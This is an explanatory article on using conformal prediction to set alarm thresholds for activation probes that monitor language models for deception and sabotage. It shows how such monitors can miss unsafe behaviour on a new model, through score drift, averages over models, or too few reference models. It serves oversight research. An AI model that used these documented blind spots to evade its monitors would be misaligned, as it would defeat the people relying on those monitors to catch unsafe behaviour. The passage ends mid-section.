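# Conformal prediction and guarantees about a single AI model from its internal signals

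## Probes, thresholds and the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a provable error rate to a predictive model's output. The proof holds for any amount of data and any model, good or bad, provided that the new data resemble the old in a precise sense called exchangeability. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the modern theory, including the "split" version of 2002, which practitioners use more often than the original because it requires much less computation.

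Researchers in AI safety now apply conformal prediction to monitors that use a language model's internal signals. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and returns a score for some property or behaviour, such as whether the model's current statement is false. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction provides a rule for choosing the threshold and a guarantee such as "the monitor misses at most 5% of unsafe cases".

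The promise is easiest to justify when the calibration cases (the labelled cases used to set the threshold) and the new cases come from the same model. But a laboratory might calibrate a probe on twenty older models (the reference models), whose unsafe behaviour it has had time to collect and label, and then want the same promise for a new model (the target model). Whether the 5% still holds depends on what the laboratory sampled when it set the threshold, and on whether the promise is about the target model itself or about models in general.

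### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activations h(x) that a model produces on a text x, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results plus a constant: s(x) = w·h(x) + b. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits w and b by minimising the logistic loss, a standard method. Each training transcript has a label y, which is +1 if the transcript contains a falsehood and −1 otherwise, and training chooses w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))). This loss is large when a score is far on the wrong side of zero and almost nothing when it is far on the right side, so minimising it pushes the scores of the two kinds of transcript apart. Training changes only the probe's parameters and leaves the language model frozen.

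A probe can also predict behaviour before it happens. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict what Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, would do. The probes used activations from the 18th of the model's 32 layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For 83% of the requests in a collection of malicious and benign ones, the probe made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. Fewer than a thousand training examples were often enough.

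The score is only relative. A score of 2 means little more than that the activations lie further in the direction of the unsafe training examples than they do at a score of 1. The score also doesn't reveal secret intentions. Gao (2026) makes this point formally in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A frozen model computes its activations from its input, so someone who had the complete input, the model and unlimited computing power could learn nothing more from the activations. A probe makes it possible to extract some of that information with little computation.

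### Ranking, thresholds and two kinds of error

Papers on probes usually summarise performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A value of 0.5 means the probe ranks cases no better than chance, and 1 means it scores every unsafe case above every safe one.

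A working monitor flags every case that scores at or above a threshold t. The missed-detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that score below t, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that score t or above. As t rises, the false-alarm rate falls or stays the same, and the missed-detection rate rises or stays the same. Gao writes that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC", a measure that summarizes performance across all thresholds rather than at the one in use.

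A probe can rank unsafe cases above safe ones very reliably and still miss many of them when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. This probe detected 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Gao reports a more extreme result on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, although Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and labels the result insufficiently supported. High AUROC and poor detection can occur together because the AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, while detection at a low false-alarm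 rate depends on how the unsafe cases compare with the few highest-scoring safe ones.

Tight false-alarm budgets are common because safe cases vastly outnumber unsafe ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750.

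### Exchangeability

A sequence of cases (Z₁, …, Zₙ) is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged, meaning that (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every reordering σ. Exchangeable cases are identically distributed but need not be independent.

Suppose we shuffle 100 unsafe transcripts from one model, use the first 99 for calibration and treat the last as the new case. Each transcript was equally likely to end up last. The transcripts are exchangeable but not independent, since one used for calibration cannot also be the new case. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable too.

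*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example where exchangeability fails. Its guardrail compares texts for similarity rather than reading activations as a probe does, but the threshold works in the same way. The researchers set the threshold so that the guardrail flagged none of the 192 legitimate calibration replies from each of two models. On legitimate replies to new request templates with new source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.81%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.94%) from the other. If the calibration and test replies had been exchangeable, the probability that the 15 highest scores would all fall in the test half would have been below one in 30,000, and the corresponding probability for 69 is far smaller. The experiment cannot separate the effects of templates and formats because both changed together, but it shows that a threshold with no false alarms in calibration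 can still produce them when the kind of case changes.

Exchangeability is therefore an assumption about where the next case will come from. A laboratory can sometimes ensure it by shuffling the cases. When the laboratory does not control where the next case comes from, it has to argue that the assumption holds.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

For a monitor that must not miss unsafe behaviour, the procedure runs as follows.

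1. Train the probe on one set of labelled cases, then freeze it.
2. Take n further unsafe cases, the calibration set, and compute the probe score of each.
3. Choose a target missed-detection rate α and compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold t at the k-th lowest calibration score. If k is zero, flag everything.
5. Flag a new case if its score is t or higher.

With 99 unsafe calibration cases and a 5% target, k = 0.05 × (99 + 1) = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Standard conformal prediction returns a "prediction set" of labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The monitor is a special case because leaving a case unflagged means excluding "unsafe" from its prediction set.

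The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It assumes that the new case is unsafe and exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases. Because the probe was already frozen, the same fixed function produces all 100 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside for now, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. The monitor misses the new case if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most four calibration scores are lower than the new one, meaning the new case has one of the ranks 1 to 5, which has probability 5/100.

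The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. The monitor flags a score equal to the threshold, so it misses only scores strictly below the threshold. Such a score has at most four calibration scores at or below it, so its rank is at most five however one breaks the ties, and the probability of a miss is at most 5/100. For general n, the same argument gives at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than α.

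The "+ 1" counts the new case among the cases to be ranked, and leaving it out breaks the guarantee. With 100 calibration cases, a laboratory might take 5% of them, which is five, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score so that exactly five fall below it. It would then miss a new case that ranked among the lowest six of 101, which has a 5.9% chance of happening. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which keeps the chance at 4.95%. In practice, other ways of choosing a threshold can err by more than this. At a 1% false-alarm target, on test data from the same distribution as the calibration data, *ConformalGuard* found that the non-conformal alternatives were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, with an overshoot of 3.0 points when Claude supplied the scores. Conformal thresholds stayed within the target.

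The calibration cases must not have been used to train the probe. A probe tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so its scores on them would not be comparable to its score on a new case. If the guarantee is about unsafe cases, the calibration cases must also all be unsafe. A bound on the overall error rate for mixed traffic guarantees very little about unsafe cases. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe, a monitor that flags nothing misses every unsafe case but has an overall error rate of 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that calibrating separately within each class gives a guarantee for each class.

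A probe can be called "conformal" without having the conformal guarantee. Ashok and May state the standard guarantee, but the rule they ran picks the lowest confidence level at which 90% of the probe's confident predictions on the validation set were right. This controls accuracy among the cases the probe answers, which is a different quantity from the one in the standard guarantee and is not covered by the rank argument. Their high accuracy figures are good measurements, but no theorem guarantees them.

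The same proof, reversed, bounds the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set by counting down from the highest score among safe cases. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for models that control robots. A robot's task takes many steps, and any step could set off the alarm, so the researchers use the highest score in each episode as the score for the whole episode. Without an adjustment like this, false alarms accumulate. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40.1% per task if the task has ten independent chances of an alarm. Each calibration case must therefore be the same unit that the guarantee covers, which here is a whole episode.

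### What a poor probe does

The proof does not depend on how well the probe separates safe from unsafe cases. If a random number generator replaced the probe, the 100 scores would still be exchangeable, the new case would still have a random rank, and the monitor would still miss an unsafe case with probability 5/100. But the monitor would also flag about 95% of safe cases, because random scores have the same distribution for both classes and the threshold has 95% of the unsafe cases above it. A probe that returned the same score for every text would miss no unsafe cases, but only because the monitor would flag every case.

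A rough calculation shows how good a probe must be for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow two bell curves of equal width (an idealisation), and that the threshold misses exactly 5% of unsafe cases.

| AUROC of the probe | Share of safe cases flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.92 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 9% |

Too few calibration cases have the same effect as a bad probe. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 unsafe calibration cases, k rounds down to zero, and the theorem supports only flagging everything.

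The calibration procedure guarantees the limit on missed detections, while the probe determines how useful the monitor is. This is attractive for safety work because nobody has to understand why the probe works to trust the 5% limit. However, the guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability.

### Twenty models and the twenty-first

The laboratory with twenty reference models first has to decide what "the same probe" means for a new model. Activations from different models can differ in length and in what each number encodes, so weights learned on one model do not generally work on another. The laboratory can either repeat the same training recipe on every model or have one model read the transcripts of all the others and apply the probe to that model's activations. *Telling FIBS* specifies its six layers as fractions of a model's depth, so its recipe can be repeated on models with different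 numbers of layers. *AgentDecept* used a single reading model when it replayed transcripts written by Gemini and applied its probe to activations from GLM-4.7-Flash.

Results may vary a good deal from model to model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance level for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for the versions trained to reason. They measured the accuracy of freshly trained probes, not missed-detection rates at a fixed threshold, but the differences make it hard to assume that scores from different models have the same distribution.

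Suppose that the laboratory collects 100 unsafe transcripts from each of its twenty reference models. It has sampled prompts within each model, and it has also sampled the models themselves from some larger population. Pooling the 2,000 transcripts and applying the split conformal recipe would ignore which model each transcript came from. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with patients from different hospitals and pupils from different schools, where pooling is a problem because observations from one group tend to resemble each other more than they resemble those from other groups. Each old transcript shares its model with 99 others in the pool, while the new transcript shares its model with none. Swapping the new transcript with an old one would therefore change the pattern of resemblances, so the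 2,001 cases are not exchangeable. Hierarchical conformal prediction, a variant of the method, avoids this problem by treating whole models, rather than individual transcripts, as the exchangeable units.

An average guarantee, which statisticians call "marginal", bounds the error rate averaged over everything random in the procedure: the calibration set, the new case and, where models are sampled, the target model. If S is the score of a new unsafe case and T is the threshold, this means that P(S < T) ≤ 5%, where the probability includes the draw of the target model. A per-model guarantee holds the target model fixed, and means that P(S < T | target model = m) ≤ 5% for the particular model m that the laboratory is about to use.

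An average guarantee can hold even when the monitor fails badly on a particular model. For example, a monitor might catch every unsafe case from nineteen out of twenty models in a population and miss every unsafe case from the rest. Its average missed-detection rate would be 5%, the guaranteed rate. If a new model is one of those the monitor fails on, the monitor will miss all of its unsafe cases without violating the theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn more generally that a marginal guarantee permits too many errors in one subgroup as long as another has fewer than its share.

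If the laboratory had 99 labelled unsafe cases from the target model itself, ordinary split conformal prediction would give it a per-model guarantee, since the model would stay fixed and only the cases would vary. The 5% would still be an average over possible calibration sets. For independent cases and scores without ties, the threshold's missed-detection rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, so about one calibration set in twenty yields a threshold that misses more than 9% of unsafe cases. Confidence bounds computed from the target model's own cases can account for this variation. However, a laboratory with a new model usually has few such cases or none, which is why it turned to the twenty older models. An average over models may be good enough for someone who oversees many releases, but the team about to release the twenty-first model needs the per-model guarantee, or at least a reason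 to believe that its model is not one of the exceptions.

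## Theorems: what calibration on many models proves about a new one

Pooling transcripts from several models makes a calibration set look larger than it is. In an extreme case, a laboratory has ten reference models with 100 unsafe transcripts each, and its probe gives every transcript from the same model the same score. Split conformal prediction with a 5% target would set the threshold at the 50th-lowest of the 1,000 scores, which is the score of the lowest-scoring model. A new model from the same population has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all ten reference models, and the monitor would then miss all of its unsafe transcripts. Averaged over new models, the missed-detection rate is therefore 9.1%, not the 5% target.

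The 1,000 transcripts in this example provide only ten separate pieces of information, one per model. Real scores vary between transcripts from the same model, so less information is usually lost, but the rank argument behind split conformal prediction can't be used to work out how much less.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied the problem for data such as repeated observations on each patient in a medical database. In one of their solutions, "subsampling once", the laboratory draws one transcript at random from each reference model and ignores the rest. The drawn transcripts and the new case are then each a random transcript from a random model, so together they are exchangeable and ordinary split conformal prediction applies. With twenty reference models and a 5% target,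 k = 0.05 × 21, which rounds down to 1. The threshold is the lowest of the twenty scores, and a new case falls below it with probability at most 1/21. The drawback is that the laboratory discards 1,980 of its 2,000 transcripts, and the threshold can change a great deal depending on which twenty it draws.

Hierarchical conformal prediction uses all of the transcripts. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) builds the method on a condition called hierarchical exchangeability. The transcripts of model k form a group (Z_{k,1}, …, Z_{k,N_k}), and the target model is group K + 1. The condition holds if neither shuffling the K + 1 groups nor shuffling the transcripts within any one group changes the joint distribution of the data. Drawing models independently from one population, and then drawing transcripts independently from each model, satisfies this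 condition.

The method gives each reference model a total weight of 1/(K + 1) and divides it equally among that model's transcripts, so each transcript of model k has weight 1/((K + 1)N_k). The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to a placeholder for the target model, whose scores nobody has seen. Lee and colleagues put the placeholder at plus infinity because in their notation a high score marks an unusual case. For a monitor that must not miss unsafe behaviour, the unusual unsafe case is the one with a low probe score, so the placeholder belongs at minus infinity. The weighted distribution of scores is then

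ν = Σₖ Σᵢ [1/((K + 1)N_k)] · δ(s_{k,i}) + [1/(K + 1)] · δ(−∞),

where δ(s) stands for a unit of weight placed at the score s. The threshold T is the highest calibration score for which the total weight strictly below it is no more than α. If every model supplies a single transcript, this is the split conformal rule again.

The proof depends on the placeholder. If the laboratory had labelled unsafe transcripts from the target model, it could compute a threshold from all K + 1 models, weighted equally. Under hierarchical exchangeability, the new case would be a random transcript from a random one of those models, so the probability that it scored below this threshold would be at most α. In reality the target model's scores are missing, and the placeholder treats them all as minus infinity. This can only lower the threshold, and lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed cases,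 so the bound still holds.

Lee and colleagues prove that the probability of flagging a new unsafe case is at least 1 − α. If no two models share a score, it is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), which is close to the target when there are many models. With 399 reference models and a 5% target for missed detections, the missed-detection rate is between 4.5% and 5%. With twenty models, the upper limit on the probability of flagging is above 100%, so the missed-detection rate may be far below the target.

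Lee and colleagues compared the available methods in a simulation with a 20% error target, where observations from the same group were correlated. "Pooling CDFs", another method from Dunn and colleagues, averages the groups' score distributions without a placeholder. When the groups are the same size, it is almost the same as pooling the transcripts. "Double conformal" finds a threshold within each group and then takes a cautious value across the groups.

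| Method | Error with 10 calibration groups of 2 | Error with 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Pooling CDFs | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| Subsampling once | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Double conformal | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Pooling overshot its target by 3.4 percentage points with ten groups and by half a point with fifty. Lee and colleagues also prove that the overshoot is at most (1 − α)/(K + 1). With a 5% target (α) and twenty models (K), pooling therefore still guarantees a missed-detection rate of at most about 9.5%, provided that the models supply equal numbers of transcripts. This bound assumes that the models are exchangeable with one another, and it shrinks as models are added.

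Hierarchical exchangeability restricts how the laboratory may collect its data. If all twenty reference models answer the same 100 prompts and the target model answers new ones, swapping the target with a reference model would change the joint distribution, because only the reference models share prompts. Drawing fresh prompts for every model avoids this. The models that supplied the probe's training data do not count towards K, so a laboratory that uses ten of its twenty models for training has ten left for calibration. If it instead trains a separate probe on each model, it has to use the same training recipe for all of them, including the target. Every group must also contain at least one case, so a reference model that never produced an unsafe transcript drops out, and the guarantee then concerns models that sometimes produce them.

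### The price in models

A usable threshold exists only if the placeholder's weight, 1/(K + 1), is at most the allowed error α, which means K ≥ (1 − α)/α. A 5% target requires at least 19 reference models, and a 1% target requires at least 99. With fewer, the threshold is minus infinity and the monitor flags everything.

This condition does not depend on the number of transcripts, so a laboratory with ten models and a million transcripts from each still cannot obtain a 5% guarantee. With exactly 19 models, the placeholder takes up the entire 5%, so the threshold is the lowest score among all the calibration transcripts. Collecting more transcripts can lower that threshold but not raise it.

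Using 20 models is barely better, because the placeholder still takes 1/21, or 4.76%, of the total weight, and each of the 2,000 transcripts has a weight of 1/2,100. That leaves room for five transcripts below the threshold, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, whereas pooling would have put it at the 100th-lowest. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on the new model, the monitor can miss only 0.25% of the reference models' unsafe transcripts. Mallick and colleagues show that, in general, the method calibrates to a level (1 − α)/K above the one it guarantees, a difference of 4.75 percentage points here.

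This caution increases false alarms. Take the idealised probe with an AUROC of about 0.98, which flagged 9% of safe cases at a 5% missed-detection rate, and suppose that its two bell curves are the same for every model. At a missed-detection rate of 0.25%, the monitor would flag about 42% of safe cases. The extra false alarms come from having only twenty models, since the probe itself is no worse than before.

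Dunn and colleagues give a higher minimum of k ≥ 2/α − 1 groups, which is 39 at α = 5%. Their prediction sets are intervals, so the allowed error rate α is split equally between the two ends. A monitor has only one threshold, so the full α can apply to it.

### What an average over models allows

An average guarantee can hide partial failures as well as complete ones. Suppose that, at its current threshold, the monitor misses 1% of unsafe cases from 95% of models and 81% from the other 5%. The average miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 81% = 5%, so a 5% guarantee still holds. The laboratory might also have no warning, because the chance that twenty independently drawn reference models include none with the 81% miss rate is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the target model does have that miss rate, the monitor still flags 19% of its unsafe cases, so it would not look broken.

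Markov's inequality limits how common such models can be. Let r be the target model's missed-detection rate. If the average of r is at most α, then for any c > 1 the probability that r is at least cα is at most 1/c, because otherwise those models alone would push the average above α. If α is 5%, at most half of the models can have a rate of 10% or more, at most one in ten can have a rate of 50% or more, and at most one in twenty can have a rate of 100%. At most 6.2% of models can have a rate of 81% or more, so the example above, where 5% of models have that rate, is close to the worst case the guarantee allows.

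*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves this bound for individual inputs, and the same argument applies to individual models. It also gives a second bound, from Cantelli's inequality, that depends on how much the rates vary. If σ is the standard deviation of r across models, then at most a share δ of models can have a rate of α + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) or more. With σ equal to 3 percentage points, at most one model in ten can have a rate of 14% or more, whereas Markov's inequality gives a threshold of 50% for the same share. In the population of 1% and 81% models, σ is 17.4 points, and the bound for one model in twenty is exactly 81%.

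However, σ is unknown. The largest σ compatible with a 5% average is 21.8 points, and with that value Cantelli's bound is never tighter than Markov's. Colombo shows how to estimate the variance from data, but the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error. For 95% confidence with twenty models, this allowance is 0.91, which exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance of a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 166,000 models. A sharper analysis would need fewer, because Colombo's method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is crude. But twenty models are too few to establish that their rates are nearly equal without assumptions about how the rates are distributed.

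### Controlling the square of the error rate

Lee and colleagues have a stronger guarantee, which they call second-moment coverage. It bounds the average squared error rate: E[r²] ≤ α². Squaring gives large rates much more weight, so a few models with very high error rates can violate the bound even when most models have low ones. In the 1%/81% population, the average of r² is 0.033, thirteen times the permitted 0.0025.

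Their method, HCP², uses pairs of transcripts from the same model. If a model's missed-detection rate at some threshold is r, and two of its unsafe transcripts are independent, the monitor misses both with probability r². It misses both exactly when the higher of the two probe scores is below the threshold. HCP² therefore replaces each model's scores with the higher score from every pair of its transcripts, gives each model equal weight as before, and sets the threshold so that the total weight below it is at most α² instead of α. Markov's inequality applied to r² then shows that the target model's missed-detection rate is at least c times the promised rate with probability at most 1/c².

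| Target model's missed-detection rate | Highest possible probability, average guarantee of 5% | Highest possible probability, second-moment guarantee at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 50% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 20% | 4% |
| 50% or more | 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.25% |

This requires more reference models: 399, because the placeholder's weight must now be no more than α² = 0.0025. In principle the method extends to higher powers of r, using triples of transcripts and so on, but Lee and colleagues do not consider this practical unless the number of groups is massive. At α = 0.05, the third power would require 7,999 reference models.

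A laboratory could also get the same bound by running ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction with a target of 0.25%, because r is never more than 1 and so r² is never more than r. That also takes 399 models, and it usually lowers the threshold much further than HCP² does. How far HCP² has to lower the average error rate depends on whether scores behave alike across groups. In one simulation with a 20% target, Lee and colleagues used a score that ignored large differences in variability between groups. The average squared error rate under the ordinary method was 0.111, against a target of 0.04, and HCP² had to halve the average error rate to 10% to bring the squared rate down to about 0.04. When they rescaled the score to allow for these differences, the average squared error rate under the ordinary method was already 0.041, and HCP² changed the average error rate only from 19.8% to 19.2%.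 For probes, this suggests that making scores comparable between models would make the error rate more even and reduce how far HCP² has to lower its average.

The theorem behind HCP² has stricter conditions than the one behind the basic method. The groups must be independent draws from one population, the measurements within a group must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the guarantee covers only the kind of group that yields at least two measurements. This last restriction has no effect if the number of measurements is unrelated to the group. A laboratory can make the transcripts independent by drawing prompts at random for each model. Two unsafe transcripts per model should be easy to obtain, although models that misbehave very rarely may not produce them.

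Independence between models is much harder to defend. Developers build successive releases from the same data and methods, and sometimes fine-tune several models from one parent. Such models can resemble one another because they share an origin, as transcripts from a single model do. If twenty models come from five families, it may be right to count families instead of models, which would make K five. The same concern applies to the basic method, since a target model from a new family is not exchangeable with reference models from old ones.

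### Why no method can promise a rate for every unseen model

The team about to release the target model wants a per-model guarantee. A family of impossibility theorems shows that no use of the reference models can provide one unless the laboratory assumes something about the population of models.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the version that fits a monitor best, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α separately for each input x, whatever distribution the data come from, then at almost every x that has zero probability of being drawn, its prediction set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. When the method predicts a number instead of a label, its prediction interval must have infinite expected length, according to the restatement in *The limits of distribution-free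 conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019).

For a monitor, the conditioning variable is the target model's identity, and the output is either flag or no flag.

1. Take any method that sets its alarms from reference models and keeps every model's missed-detection rate at or below 5%, for every possible population of models.
2. Choose any score v, including one that is typical of safe behaviour.
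3. Alter the population by changing a tiny fraction of its models, among them the target, so that all of their unsafe cases score v.
4. If the fraction is small enough, the reference models almost certainly include none of the altered ones, so the calibration data look the same as before.
5. The method must still catch 95% of the altered target's unsafe cases, so it must flag a score of v from this model with a probability of about 95% or more.
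6. In the original population, the method sees the same calibration data, the same model identity and the same score, so it flags v just as often there.

Since v was arbitrary, the monitor must flag every score from the unseen model about 95% of the time, whether the case is safe or unsafe. A random number generator in place of the probe would achieve the same result. This conclusion holds however good the probe is and however many reference models there are. It holds even if the method reads the target model's weights. The altered population can contain a model with the same weights but different unsafe behaviour only if nothing known in advance links weights to behaviour, but any such link would be an assumption about models, and the theorem concerns methods that make none.

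In practice, few people believe that models are this arbitrary, and a laboratory might reasonably expect two models with similar training to have similar missed-detection rates. Barber and colleagues cite work that assumes this kind of smoothness and obtains conditional coverage in the limit of unlimited data. But the calibration data cannot confirm the assumption for a model they do not include, so support for it has to come from elsewhere. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, lists two exceptions to the impossibility result: the true distribution is known or postulated, or the input is an "atom", meaning that it has a positive probability of being drawn. Vovk explains that, for an atom, the method can ignore all data except earlier cases with exactly the same input. For a monitor, this means calibrating on labelled cases from the target model itself.

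A slightly weaker guarantee is not much easier to get. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee for every subgroup, however defined, that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Running the ordinary method with a target of αδ achieves this. For example, if the monitor misses at most 0.5% of unsafe cases on average over all models, it misses at most 5% on average over any tenth of them. This takes 199 reference models. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, apart from a variant that sometimes returns an empty prediction at random.

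The laboratory can get weaker guarantees if it fixes the groups in advance. For instance, it could calibrate separately on models trained to reason and on all others to get an average guarantee within each group. But a 5% target requires at least 19 models in each group, so splitting twenty models into two groups of ten leaves neither with a usable threshold.

A laboratory could also ask for a guarantee over models close to the target on a list of measured characteristics. Barber and colleagues show that with 20 calibration cases and 41 or more characteristics, a guarantee for every ball of similar cases is again no better than the trivial solution. Lee and Ren (2025) extend the second-moment idea in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*. They average the error rate over a neighbourhood of each input and bound the mean square of these local averages, which does not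 require repeated measurements at the same input. Applied to models, this bound would describe the target's neighbours on average, and the target could still be worse than its neighbours.

### Bounds that hold for most models

Reference models alone can support at most a statement about the target model's own missed-detection rate that holds for most models. Suppose the laboratory fixes a threshold without using the K reference models and knows each reference model's missed-detection rate at this threshold, r₁, …, r_K. If the target model is exchangeable with them, its rate is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 rates, ignoring ties. The probability that its rate exceeds the highest reference rate is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), which is 4.8% with twenty reference models.

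The laboratory can use the same idea to choose the threshold. For each reference model, it finds the highest threshold at which that model's missed-detection rate is no more than 5%, and it adopts the lowest of these K thresholds. The target model's rate exceeds 5% only if the target needs a lower threshold than all K reference models, which again has probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 or more reference models, there is at least a 95% chance that the monitor misses no more than 5% of the target model's unsafe cases.

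This is stronger than the average guarantee because the 5% refers to the target model itself, and a separate probability covers the chance that the target is an exception. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, since it allows the monitor to fail on up to one model in twenty and doesn't limit how badly it fails. In the 1%/81% population, for example, the worst of twenty rates is 1% whenever the sample contains no bad model, but the target could still be one that the monitor misses 81% of the time.

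The probability 1/(K + 1) is an average over possible collections of reference models. A laboratory has only one collection, and its models might all happen to be easy to monitor. It needs 59 independently drawn models to be 95% confident that the worst observed rate is an upper bound for at least 95% of the population. If the worst observed rate fails to cover 95% of the population, then every model drawn came from outside the worst 5%. For n independent draws, this has probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The calculation is a special case of a binomial formula that Vovk gives for ordinary calibration cases.

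| Statement about the worst observed rate | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| Covers 95% of the population, with 95% confidence | 59 |
| The same, using the second-worst rate instead | 93 |
| Covers 99% of the population, with 95% confidence | 299 |

With twenty models, the laboratory can be only 64% confident that the worst rate covers 95% of the population, or it can keep 95% confidence and claim to cover only 86%. These figures assume that the models are drawn independently, so they are less reliable if the models come in families.

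Both kinds of bound also assume that the laboratory knows each reference model's rate exactly, but it can only estimate these rates from a limited number of transcripts. If the monitor catches all 100 unsafe transcripts from one model, its true missed-detection rate on that model could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. If it does this for all twenty models, the laboratory has to allow for twenty chances of being misled, so it can only be 95% confident that all twenty rates are below about 5.8%. Lowering this figure to 1% would take about 600 unsafe transcripts from each model, with no misses.

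## Theorems: when the new model is unlike the reference models

Every bound so far assumes that the target model is exchangeable with the reference models. Mallick and colleagues describe this as a requirement that a group's identity not help to distinguish the test group from the others. Laboratories rarely choose their targets in a way that meets this requirement. They want a guarantee for a particular model because it is the newest, the largest or the first product of a new training method.

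### How models stop being exchangeable

Suppose that unsafe scores drift slightly lower with each release. The newest of 21 models then always has the lowest scores, which would happen with probability 1/21 if the models were exchangeable. One rule finds the threshold that gives each reference model a 5% missed-detection rate and adopts the lowest of these. Under this drift, the target's missed-detection rate always exceeds 5%, although not by much if the drift is slow.

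A difference in size or training method doesn't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't affect the scores. But a laboratory that has never labelled unsafe cases from a model of that size can't check whether the difference affects the scores.

Exchangeability also fails when developers fine-tuned the target from one of the reference models. The laboratory could benefit from this, since a closely related model is better evidence about the target than a distantly related one, but hierarchical conformal prediction weights all twenty reference models equally.

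Because unsafe transcripts are scarce, some reference models may also have been deliberately trained to produce them. If that training makes the misbehaviour blatant, the reference scores will be too high, and so will the threshold. The monitor would then miss subtler misbehaviour that the target learned in ordinary training. Adding more such models doesn't help, because the target doesn't come from the population of deliberately trained models.

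Finally, the relation between score and behaviour may change. The direction in activation space that marks falsehoods in older models might mark something else in the target model, or mark falsehoods less strongly. Experiments that apply a fixed probe to an updated model can measure this change, but the theorems have to assume something about it.

### What a fall in scores costs

The idealised probe with an AUROC of 0.98 shows how sensitive a threshold is to a shift in scores. Its scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe cases and 3 for unsafe cases. A threshold of 3 − 1.645 = 1.355 misses 5% of unsafe cases and flags 8.8% of safe ones. If the target's unsafe scores are d standard deviations lower and its safe scores are unchanged, the missed-detection rate becomes Φ(d − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

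| Fall in unsafe scores | Missed-detection rate at the old threshold | AUROC on the target | Safe cases flagged at the threshold that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 0.96 | 20% |
| One standard deviation | 26.0% | 0.92 | 36% |

A fall of one standard deviation multiplies missed detections by five, but the AUROC remains at a level many papers would report as a success.

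The operator would have trouble noticing this change, because the false-alarm rate stays at 8.8%. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, the share of all traffic that the monitor flags falls only from 9.63% to 9.42%. Even a laboratory that knew the old share exactly would need about 80,000 unlabelled transcripts for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### A change in scores and a change in what they mean

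The joint distribution of scores and behaviour factorises in two ways:

P(s, unsafe) = P(s) · P(unsafe | s) = P(unsafe) · P(s | unsafe).

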